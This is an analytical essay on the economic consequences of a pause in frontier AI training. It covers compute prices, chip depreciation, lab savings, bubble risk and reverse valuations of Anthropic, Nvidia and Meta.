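For most of 2026, computing power was scarce. By May the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough capacity to meet demand. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing and paid significantly more for it than under its multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). But Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) said in June that some computing was getting cheaper to rent.

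These prices reflect labs' need for chips for both research and inference. A pause would remove part of that demand. Rents would probably fall, as McCluskey also expects, so many chips could stay in use but earn less for their owners.

McKinsey forecasts that the data-centre capacity used for inference will grow from 21 gigawatts in 2025 to 93 in 2030, or about 35% a year. At that rate, the surplus would last roughly two and a half years, by which time inference would fill all the AI data centres of 2025, including those now used for training. It might last longer, because the forecast assumes that models keep improving and attracting new customers.

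A lab that cannot train a better model may also still get better answers by letting its existing one use more computing on each task. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce about eight times as much text as ordinary ones, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Yicai. Anthropic has said that an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that a group of agents uses about fifteen times as many as a chat.

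Customers would still have to find this extra work worth paying for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. After a pause, businesses would have to find profitable work for tens of millions of agents no more capable than those they already had.

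### How quickly chips lose value

Chips lose value because they wear out and because better ones replace them. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the price of computing falls to match, a chip loses about 23% of its remaining value every year even without wear, leaving it worth 46% of its original price after three years and 27% after five. The rise in rents in early 2026 shows that a shortage can outweigh this decline for a while.

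Older chips may fall behind faster for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New equipment may therefore be better at running agents than its calculating speed suggests. But if some of the gain came from software, old chips might benefit too. vLLM, a widely used free program, lets the same hardware handle two to four times as much work by using memory better.

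Chipmakers could still design better chips during a pause in training, but cloud companies would buy fewer of them, so chips already in use would face less competition. According to Yicai's article, older and mid-range chips are good enough for some inference tasks, although the largest models and longest conversations still need the best hardware. Owners could therefore wait longer to replace many of their chips.

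Most of the world's AI chips are also new. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old. Owners could put off most replacements for several years, which would help their cash flow. But they would have recovered little of what they paid for the newest chips, so they would be particularly exposed to a fall in rents.

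### What the labs would save

A pause could lengthen the useful life of models too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that leads on AI tests have a half-life of six to twelve months. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion developing a model that earns $1 billion a month after running costs. The lab loses $2 billion if a better model replaces it after eight months, but makes $14 billion if the model sells at the same rate for two years.

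The lab would also spend less on the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so without the training costs its loss would have been $1.1 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

The saving could be larger now that Anthropic has grown. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*) and made an operating loss of $567 million. If a third of that spending went on research and training, avoiding that third would have turned the loss into a profit of more than $2.5 billion.

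A pause that applied to every lab would make profit before training costs a more realistic measure. Investors are usually right to be suspicious of that measure. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training is part of the cost of the product, because labs have to keep doing it to stay in business. But labs have to keep training mainly because their rivals do, so if all of them paused, a lab could stop without being overtaken.

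The savings might take years to arrive, because a lab that has promised to pay for computing power saves nothing by leaving it idle. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. To benefit soon, Anthropic would need to use the freed capacity to serve paying customers.

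### Rivals catching up

If the best models stopped improving, other companies could catch up with them. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued on 14 September that AI spending might not fall if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, because Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to close the gap. He added that China was not slowing, and its lab Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this argument, chipmakers would still have customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic could lose their lead.

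Ives was discussing a slowdown by two companies. Under a binding pause that covered every country, rivals could catch up with the leaders but could not legally overtake them. If only the United States paused, Chinese labs could do both. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own.

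Competition can push prices down quickly. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures that Yicai reports. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after.

Frontier labs now avoid most of this fall by replacing their models before cheaper rivals match them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is small compared with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Labs would lose this protection during a pause, because they could not release better models at higher prices.

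A pause might also slow the fall in prices, since cheap models are often trained on the outputs of better ones. Prices would probably keep falling, though, because a limit on capability, or on the computing power used in a training run, would still let developers build smaller, cheaper models that match the best existing ones.

Lower prices don't have to reduce profits. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a task that costs it $5 to run. If both amounts fall 13-fold and customers buy 13 times as much, profit stays the same. In China, use has grown even faster. The country's National Data Administration counted about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. Prices falling 13-fold a year would fall 169-fold over two years. But use grew from a very low base, and much of the growth may have come from better models.

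The greater danger to labs is a rival that has an equally good model and charges barely more than its costs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Fortune (2026), expects the language model business to resemble airlines, which have high costs, fierce competition and small profit margins. PitchBook is more optimistic about Anthropic because it thinks large customers will stay after a lab loses its lead. They have built the lab's model into their systems, and PitchBook thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't offer the same support. The difficulty of switching could protect a lab for a time, but it would matter less if a rival's equally capable model cost a tenth as much.

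A price war among labs threatens data-centre owners less than the labs themselves, because a cheap model still needs chips to run on. If a customer moves from Claude to a free Chinese model hosted by Amazon, Anthropic loses the revenue, but Amazon still sells the computing power. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose some value, and a more efficient model might need fewer chips. Even so, Luria's argument is stronger for owners of data centres than for companies whose main asset is a frontier model.

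### Unfinished sites and limits on total computing

Luria's argument is about capacity that is already earning money, and a good deal of equipment is not. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million was running. The rest was still waiting for installation, power or a finished building.

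Owners would complete some of these sites even if they regretted starting them. Suppose an owner has spent $7 billion on a $10 billion data centre when a pause begins, and now expects it to earn only $5 billion. The owner would still spend the remaining $3 billion to earn that $5 billion, but would lose $5 billion overall. Projects at an earlier stage are easier to drop. When Amazon paused talks on some data-centre leases in 2025, mainly in Europe, it appeared to be going ahead with deals it had already signed, according to bank analysts cited by Gizmodo.

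How much owners lose could depend most on the design of the pause. OpenAI uses the same pool of computing power for research, training and inference, and a regulator can more easily see how big a data centre is than what its chips are doing. Governments might therefore cap total computing power instead of training alone, much as in McCluskey's scenario. Suppose a lab uses 50 units of computing power for training and 50 for inference. Under a cap of 70, it could stop training and serve more customers than before. Under a cap of 40, it would have to turn away some existing customers, and the owners of its data centres would be left with chips they could not legally use.

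## The view that AI shares are overpriced and would fall without a pause

Some analysts think AI shares are badly overpriced. McCluskey and Luria disagree about how much a pause would cost, but neither makes that claim. If these analysts are right, much of the wealth would disappear even if governments never restricted training, and that part of the loss should not count as a cost of a pause.

### How much of a fall a pause would cause

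A company's loss from a pause is its value without the pause minus its value with it. The share price on the day before the pause is an unreliable guide to the value without it, because investors may be paying too much or too little.

Suppose investors pay 100 for a company that would be worth 60 on realistic forecasts and 45 under a pause.

| | Value | Fall from the line above | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
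| Price before the pause | 100 | | |
| Realistic value without a pause | 60 | 40 | Correction of the price |
| Value with a pause | 45 | 15 | Pause |

If a pause takes the price straight from 100 to 45, shareholders lose 55. But they would have lost 40 of that without a pause, once investors accepted the realistic forecasts. The pause accounts for the other 15, which is a quarter of the company's realistic value of 60.

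The same reasoning can make a pause look more expensive. If investors had underestimated AI and the company was really worth 130, a pause that cut its value to 45 would cost 85, even though the share price would fall by only 55.

Without a pause, the price might stay near 100 for years, and anyone who sold during that time would avoid the correction and pass the loss on to the buyer. A pause would remove that chance. It could therefore cost an individual shareholder as much as 55, while present and future shareholders together would lose 15.

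A crash without a pause could be as large as the one McCluskey predicts. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), cites an estimate that a fall on the scale of the 2000 dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. McCluskey's figure for the S&P 500 under a pause is also $20 trillion, although the two estimates measure different things.

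### The revenue gap

The main evidence that AI shares are overpriced is that the industry's expected revenue looks too small to pay for its data centres. Bain & Company's widely cited estimate, in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), is that the industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short.

A year later Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue the AI industry would need. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year. Bain assumes the industry can afford to spend about a quarter of its revenue on infrastructure, so it would need revenue of $6 trillion a year.

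| | Bain's 2025 estimate | Bain's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Year covered | 2030 | 2031 |
| Yearly spending on infrastructure | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Yearly revenue needed | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Yearly revenue expected | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Gap | $0.8 trillion | At least $4.2 trillion |

Bain suggests that chatbots that carry advertising could fill $200 billion or more of the gap, self-driving vehicles and other industrial automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. The remaining amount, about $2.7 trillion a year, would have to come from products that do not exist yet. *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), Bain's own account of the estimate, also concludes that raising productivity will not be enough.

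This evidence also partly supports the view that a pause would be expensive. If the missing products need more capable models, companies could not develop those products during a pause. Shareholders' losses would depend on how much of that $2.7 trillion they already expect.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. Ramzanali cites analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan who expected $5 trillion of investment over five years, which is twice the yearly rate in Bain's 2025 estimate. They thought $650 billion of yearly revenue would justify it. By that standard, even $7.5 trillion of investment would need about $975 billion a year, less than Bain expects from existing products. But the standard looks too lenient for chips, which lose most of their value within five years. At $650 billion a year, owners would need almost eight years to earn back the $5 trillion, even with no running costs.

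The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that data-centre owners would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. If spending continues at its current pace, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure, recording it in their accounts as worth less than they paid.

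A data centre that earns 8% a year would miss the 12% target but still make money, so Gartner's gap is not a forecast of equally large losses. Gartner expects at least 70% of AI revenue to go to companies that sell models, applications and other services, rather than to data-centre owners. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon do both, so they would earn some of the revenue missing from their data centres in their other businesses. Neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, lack this second source of revenue, and Hong notes that Gartner considers them more exposed.

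Companies can also close the gap by spending less. If infrastructure spending in 2031 were $750 billion instead of $1.5 trillion, the revenue needed under Bain's method would fall from $6 trillion to $3 trillion. Hyperscalers might cope with the lower spending fairly well, for the reasons Luria gives. Chipmakers would lose half the sales that investors may be expecting, even without a pause.

### Customers financed by their suppliers

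Some of the demand for AI chips comes from companies that chipmakers have helped to fund. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a cloud company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares it bought for $10 billion, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for any computing. If the cloud company never finds customers, its shares lose value and it stops ordering chips.

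Nvidia has made many such investments. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which quotes an analyst's warning that Nvidia is now "double exposed" to a slowdown. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counts at least 293 deals since 2023 and a portfolio worth more than $100 billion. At the end of September, $48 billion of the portfolio was in eight listed companies, most of them Nvidia customers. The eight include the neocloud CoreWeave, of which Nvidia owns 10%.

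These investments are too small to explain most of the boom. At the same rate, Nvidia would invest about $77 billion in a full year, a tenth of the $780 billion that Bain expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2026. But the hyperscalers count on the labs as customers, and the labs depend on money from their suppliers, so some of the demand for the hyperscalers' data centres is circular too.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank also judged that share prices still looked high on some measures despite recent falls, and depended heavily on technology companies making the profits investors expect from AI. Earlier that month, its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned of risks to financial stability if markets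 overvalue the returns on AI or profits arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

The Bank was mainly concerned about how far losses might spread. It found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, and that AI investment had supported global growth. Its warning applies to a pause as much as to an ordinary correction, because either could cause the first failure in a chain of companies that own and lend to one another. This circular financing could lower both the 60 and the 45 in the earlier example.

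### Evidence against a bubble

The labs' revenue has grown much faster than many people expected. In March 2026, Ramzanali reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearly $20 billion and that the company expected no profit before 2029. In the third quarter, its revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, and its operating loss was only about 3% of revenue.

Together with OpenAI's $50 billion, that makes about $118 billion a year. This revenue would have to grow by roughly 60% to 70% a year to reach the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion that Bain expects from existing products in 2031. OpenAI has been growing by 77% and Anthropic faster. Reaching $6 trillion would take growth of about 120% a year for five years, and companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. These rates are only a rough guide because the labs are not the whole industry, but they suggest that Bain's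 expected revenue is plausible and the required $6 trillion much less so.

Nvidia's sales have also soared, as hyperscalers' capital expenditure has risen nearly fivefold in three years. This is weaker evidence against a bubble, because Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI, which sceptics say is too high.

AI capabilities have also improved more than some sceptics expected. In December 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* argued that marketing had vastly overrated what AI could do, and suggested that AI use by larger US companies might already have peaked. A year later, the Bank of England reported that frontier capabilities were still growing, notably in agents and open-weight models.

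Forecasts about the economy have held up better. The *Bulletin* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would raise US output by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites another Bank of England report, which estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. At that rate, AI would raise productivity by about 1% to 2% over ten years, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. Better models have so far brought the labs a lot of revenue without a comparable rise in measured productivity.

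MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. They note that spending on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. Anthropic had also lowered the valuation it wanted from its share sale from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which they took as a sign that investors had doubts. Three days after their article appeared, the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

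### Whether limits on data centres could deflate a bubble gently

In November 2026, just after voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, some analysts argued that such limits could help AI companies. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote that the backlash "might save them from themselves". In their example, an industry that can support 100 new data centres plans to build 1,000, and local opposition might spare it some of the 900 it does not need.

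MacCarthy and Klaus also think a shortage of computing power could make the race between OpenAI and Anthropic less intense. Each lab would have less reason to fear that its rival will pull ahead, so both could use more of their chips to serve paying customers. A data-centre moratorium might therefore have some of the same effects as a training pause.

But scarcity could also make the labs compete harder for chips, as Anthropic seems to have done when it paid extra for short-term computing in the third quarter. MacCarthy and Klaus concede that a focus on inference might not be profitable either. Businesses are moving work to cheaper open-weight models, and Goldman Sachs has stopped its non-engineers from using advanced AI tools.

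The restrictions would take effect slowly. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, expect a huge amount of new capacity to open in 2027 regardless, and the uncertainty to start in 2028. They think the result may eventually be a saner AI market. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report that the number of new local moratoriums rose from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026, while construction kept growing.

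Share prices can fall quickly even if restrictions come in slowly, because investors react as soon as they expect lower sales. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that analysts hoped political opposition would partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it. The article also reports that US shares lost roughly $3 trillion two days after the election, a sharp fall whatever its cause. A sharp drop in Nvidia's value could also make it harder for the company to keep funding its customers.

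### Who would get the blame for a crash

If a crash followed soon after a pause, many people would probably blame the pause for all of it. In the earlier example, they would see the price fall from 100 to 45, but nobody could observe the 60 that the company would have been worth without the pause. Opponents could therefore say the pause had cost 55, and supporters could answer only with forecasts.

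In November, Trump similarly blamed the fall in share prices on the Democrats' election victory. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares had been falling in October, after Gartner published its estimate, and think investors were mainly reacting to overinvestment. Their explanation is also hard to prove, since investors could have been worried about both overinvestment and the election result.

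Politicians have a reason to delay a pause because they could be blamed for a crash that followed it. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) describes how hard it is for Democrats to reduce electricity bills without stalling the AI investment that supports the economy. But a delay could make an eventual crash worse if companies spend the extra time building data centres that never pay for themselves. If the crash came before any pause, the pause would destroy less wealth.

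### Uses for stranded data centres

Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare for a crash so that it does not have to improvise as it did in 2008. The paper is about a crash caused by overinvestment, but some of its proposals could also apply to equipment stranded by a pause. The main one is for Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. Ramzanali also wants Congress to keep funding AI research for public purposes if companies stop.

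The paper opposes a bailout of AI companies or their lenders. If the government does give financial help, Ramzanali thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares in the companies. Other proposals would:

- restrict circular investments, opaque debt and subsidies that distort the market, and prosecute fraud
- expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs in digital work and limit the surveillance of workers
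- separate the ownership of AI models from the ownership of data centres, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking
- regulate large digital companies like utilities, under a new agency, and ban business models based on surveillance.

A public cloud would have to deal with the short useful life of AI chips. After the dot-com crash, new companies bought fibre-optic cable cheaply and used it for decades. The *Bulletin* cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who argues that three-year-old AI chips would not help newcomers in the same way, because the established companies could afford the latest ones. Researchers who need affordable computing might still find old chips useful, since they do not have to compete with Google. But the government would have to acquire the chips soon after a crash and keep paying to replace them.

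A pause could make the plan easier because chips would probably become outdated more slowly. But researchers could use the public cloud only for existing models and other scientific work, not to train models more capable than the pause allowed.

The power supply built for data centres may be harder to reuse. The *Bulletin* reports that US utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, partly to meet demand from data centres. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the magazine that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many possible futures and new power plants might find other customers, but much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary if the data centres closed. Some states are working on exit fees for data-centre owners who leave before their contracts end. Without such fees, utilities could ask regulators to let them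 recover the cost from households and other businesses.

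## How much future growth AI valuations assume

The amount of growth investors have already paid for affects both whether AI shares are overpriced and how much their owners would lose in a pause. That growth can be estimated by calculating what a company would have to earn to justify its share price. Anthropic would need a yearly profit of roughly $270 billion by 2036, about one and a half times what Nvidia earns now. It is harder to work out how much of that profit depends on better models.

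### Working backwards from a price

An ordinary valuation starts with a forecast of profits and ends with a price. A reverse valuation starts with the price and ends with the profits that would justify it. For a young company that pays its owners nothing while it grows, a simple version is:

revenue needed = price × (1 + required return)^years × (required return − later growth) ÷ profit margin

In 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Investors who require a 10% annual return need the company to be worth $3.89 trillion after ten years. If its profit then grows 3% a year, it would be worth about 14 times its yearly profit (1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03)), so that profit would have to reach $272 billion. If Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as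 profit after tax, it would need yearly revenue of $908 billion.

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion would have to grow 13-fold in ten years, or about 30% a year.

The 10% return and 30% margin come from *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, an August 2026 presentation by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. Damodaran used them to test a rumoured price of $2 trillion for Anthropic. He found that the company would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The formula above gives the same results.

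To set the required return, analysts usually add an allowance for risk to the yield on safe government bonds, close to 5% in November 2026. The allowance is a matter of judgement and changes the answer a good deal. The table shows the revenue Anthropic would need in 2036 to justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, with the yearly growth from $68 billion in brackets.

| Required return | Margin of 20% | Margin of 30% |
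|---|---|---|
| 8% | $810 billion (28%) | $540 billion (23%) |
| 10% | $1,362 billion (35%) | $908 billion (30%) |
| 12% | $2,096 billion (41%) | $1,398 billion (35%) |

Some investors may also raise their required return to account for the risk of a pause. A 5% chance each year of losing everything lowers a price about as much as adding five percentage points to the required return. Lowering the profit forecast for the same risk as well would count it twice.

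Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to the whole exercise. He argues that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years, so the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He suggests that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably comes from assuming permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. This exaggerates the effect, because at a required return of 10%, raising growth from 3% to 3.5% adds less than 8% to the value. But the table supports his general point about the importance of the inputs. A reverse valuation can show what a buyer has to believe, but it cannot show what Anthropic is worth.

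### What Anthropic's buyers have to believe

Published estimates of the revenue Anthropic needs differ widely, but some imply similar profits. The research firm New Constructs calculated that a price of $2 trillion would require revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, three times Damodaran's figure. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm assumed an after-tax margin of 10%, so the profit would be $358 billion. Damodaran's 30% margin on revenue of $1.2 trillion would give $360 billion. New Constructs and Damodaran disagree about whether Anthropic will be able to charge much more than its costs, which depends on competition and on how good its models are.

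New Constructs thinks it won't, because open models make it hard for closed ones to earn a profit. In its lowest scenario, Anthropic's revenue grows 20% a year from 2028 and the company is worth $144 billion. In a middle scenario, revenue grows 36% a year and the company is worth $1.1 trillion.

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, gave what looks like a much lower profit requirement. He told Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*, that a value above $1.4 trillion needs a path to yearly profits of at least $100 billion. At 14 times profit, $100 billion would justify $1.4 trillion only if Anthropic earned it almost at once. If investors had to wait ten years, yearly profits would need to reach about $260 billion.

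In Ritter's data on 4,110 US share offerings between 1980 and 2024, only 14 valued a company at more than 40 times its revenue over the previous year, and those 14 returned less on average than the wider market. Anthropic's offering valued it at about 42 times.

Wang reported in August that Anthropic's bankers and investors were mostly pricing the company on its forecast revenue for 2028, two years ahead, which is unusual even for fast-growing companies (*Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). At the offer price, investors paid 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue but only 7.7 times forecast 2028 revenue.

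Revenue has to grow about 15% a quarter to reach $195 billion, the middle of that forecast. It grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, so growth could slow a lot further and revenue would still reach the target. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) measured eight growth rates from the company's filing. Even the slowest would take revenue to about $193 billion in 2027, a year ahead of the forecast. But if growth kept slowing as it did in the third quarter, revenue in 2027 would be about $82 billion.

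Cape Fear Advisors then assumed revenue would grow at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. Someone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year over ten years in the fast case, but only 2.2% to 4.5% in the slow case, which is less than a government bond pays. Someone who bought at $1.5 trillion would earn roughly 5% to 8% a year in the slow case. A slowdown next year would therefore cause a lasting loss of value, even if growth afterwards were excellent.

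Damodaran also made an ordinary forecast after reading the prospectus, and arrived at almost exactly the offer price. His valuation of $1.48 trillion assumes revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74%, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经. His worst case for 2036 revenue was $200 billion and his best was $1.5 trillion. The company would therefore have to be very successful to justify the offer price, but it would not have to take over the economy.

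The share price has swung widely since. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They fell to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). With a 10% return and a 30% margin, the revenue needed in 2036 to justify the share price rose from about $810 billion at the low to $1.16 trillion at that close.

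### What a pause would do to Anthropic's value

Suppose a pause began now and Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion through 2028. If investors still paid 7.7 times 2028 revenue, the company would be worth about $520 billion, 65% below its offer value. If wider use of existing models instead doubled revenue to $136 billion, it would be worth about $1.05 trillion, 30% below the offer value.

Both results are probably too optimistic, because investors would be unlikely to pay the same multiple. They pay 7.7 times 2028 revenue because they expect rapid growth to continue. Revenue would have to grow 21% a year to get from $195 billion in 2028 to the $908 billion needed in 2036. If a pause or the regulation that followed slowed that growth, each dollar of 2028 revenue would be worth less. The table uses the same 10% return and 30% margin as before, and shows in brackets the fall from $1.5 trillion.

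| Revenue in 2028 | Growth of 21% a year afterwards | 15% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | $520 billion (65%) | $340 billion (77%) | $240 billion (84%) |
| $136 billion | $1,050 billion (30%) | $690 billion (54%) | $480 billion (68%) |

A company's value depends about as much on its growth after 2028 as on its revenue in 2028. A company that doubles its revenue by 2028 and then grows 10% a year is worth slightly less than one whose revenue stays flat until 2028 and then grows 21% a year. Investors' losses from a pause would therefore depend heavily on whether they expected capability growth to resume.

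A short pause with a full recovery would cost much less. If the pause only delayed Anthropic's $272 billion profit by two years, the company's value would fall by 17%, or about $260 billion.

Anthropic also has a lot of cash, which a pause would not destroy. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September and has since raised $119.5 billion, before expenses, from the share sale and a private placement. The total is about a sixth of the offer value. If investors apply their multiple only to the rest of the company and add the cash back, the 65% fall becomes 54% and the 30% fall becomes 25%. But Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If customers did not use that capacity, the cash could run out quickly.

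The 30% margin is not necessarily generous, even though Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, because much of its spending goes on future models. An investor quoted by Shao put Anthropic's gross margin at 85%, which implies that serving customers cost about $2.6 billion of its $17 billion revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, so at least $7.3 billion must have gone on something else, mainly research and training. Without that spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $6.8 billion, or 40% of revenue, and about 32% after tax at the 21% US federal rate.

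In practice Anthropic could not save the whole amount, and competition could force it to cut prices, which would lower its gross margin. In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that this valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. Anthropic's margin is now well above that level, but a long price war could bring it down that far.

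### Nvidia and Meta

Nvidia and Meta already make large profits, so the growth-value formula can split their prices into the value of current profits and the value of expected growth. New Constructs put Nvidia's after-tax operating profit over the latest twelve months at $184 billion and Meta's at $89 billion. The table below compares these profits with the companies' market values in November, using a required return of 10%. The last row assumes that all profit goes to the owners and grows 3% a year after the first ten years.

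| | Nvidia | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $3.99 trillion | Below $1.8 trillion |
| Yearly profit | $184 billion | $89 billion |
| No-growth value | $1.84 trillion | $0.89 trillion |
| Growth value as a share of price | 54% | At most 51% |
| Yearly profit growth needed for ten years | About 8% | At most about 7% |

Nvidia would need surprisingly little growth to justify its share price. Its revenue rose 106% in the quarter to July, according to The Information. If its profit rose by half next year, growth of about 3% a year after that would justify the price. Investors must think there is a serious chance that Nvidia's profit will soon stop growing or fall.

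Investors' expectations of growth also change quickly. To justify Nvidia's value of $4.93 trillion on 30 October, its profit had to grow about 11% a year for ten years. Three weeks later the company was valued at $3.03 trillion, which required growth of only 4.5% a year.

By this measure, Nvidia and Meta look almost equally exposed to a loss of growth, but the formula assumes that current profits would continue. That assumption is reasonable for Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, but poor for Nvidia, whose customers buy much of their equipment to expand.

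If a pause left both companies' profits unchanged at first, and profits then grew by 3% a year, Nvidia would be worth $2.63 trillion, 34% less, and Meta $1.27 trillion, at most 29% less. But if customers cut their orders and Nvidia's profit halved before growing again, Nvidia would be worth $1.31 trillion, 67% less. If its profit fell by a third instead, Nvidia would lose about 56% of its value, which is the loss McCluskey estimates for chipmakers.

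If Meta's profit grew 5% a year instead of 3%, a pause would leave its value almost unchanged. But its reported profit makes Meta look better off than it is, because companies spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts. A company that spends $100 billion on chips with a five-year life deducts only $20 billion a year. Much of Meta's spending during the boom will therefore reduce its profits later, even if a pause lets it stop buying chips. Meta is also more typical of companies that use AI than of those that rent out computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would have more to lose if frontier labs cancelled orders.

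Investors may also require different returns from the two companies. If they require 12% from Nvidia, because its sales are volatile, and 8% from Meta, growth value is 62% of Nvidia's price and at most 38% of Meta's. Nvidia's shares in other AI companies were worth $99 billion in August. If a pause made them all worthless, Nvidia would directly lose only about 2.5% of its November value. The larger danger is that those companies would stop buying chips.

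### How much growth could come from adoption

Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter. Most of that growth seems to have come from existing customers. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers who paid $100 a year earlier now pay about $900. If that rate applied across the business, customers from a year earlier supplied about 75% of third-quarter revenue.

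Anthropic released several new models during the year, so it is impossible to tell from the retention figure how much growth came from adoption and how much from capability. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI told Shao that revenue growth often depends on first reaching a capability or product threshold, and gave ChatGPT and the coding tool Claude Code as examples. Companies may take years to adopt a model that has passed such a threshold, so some of today's adoption growth comes from earlier capability growth and would continue during a pause.

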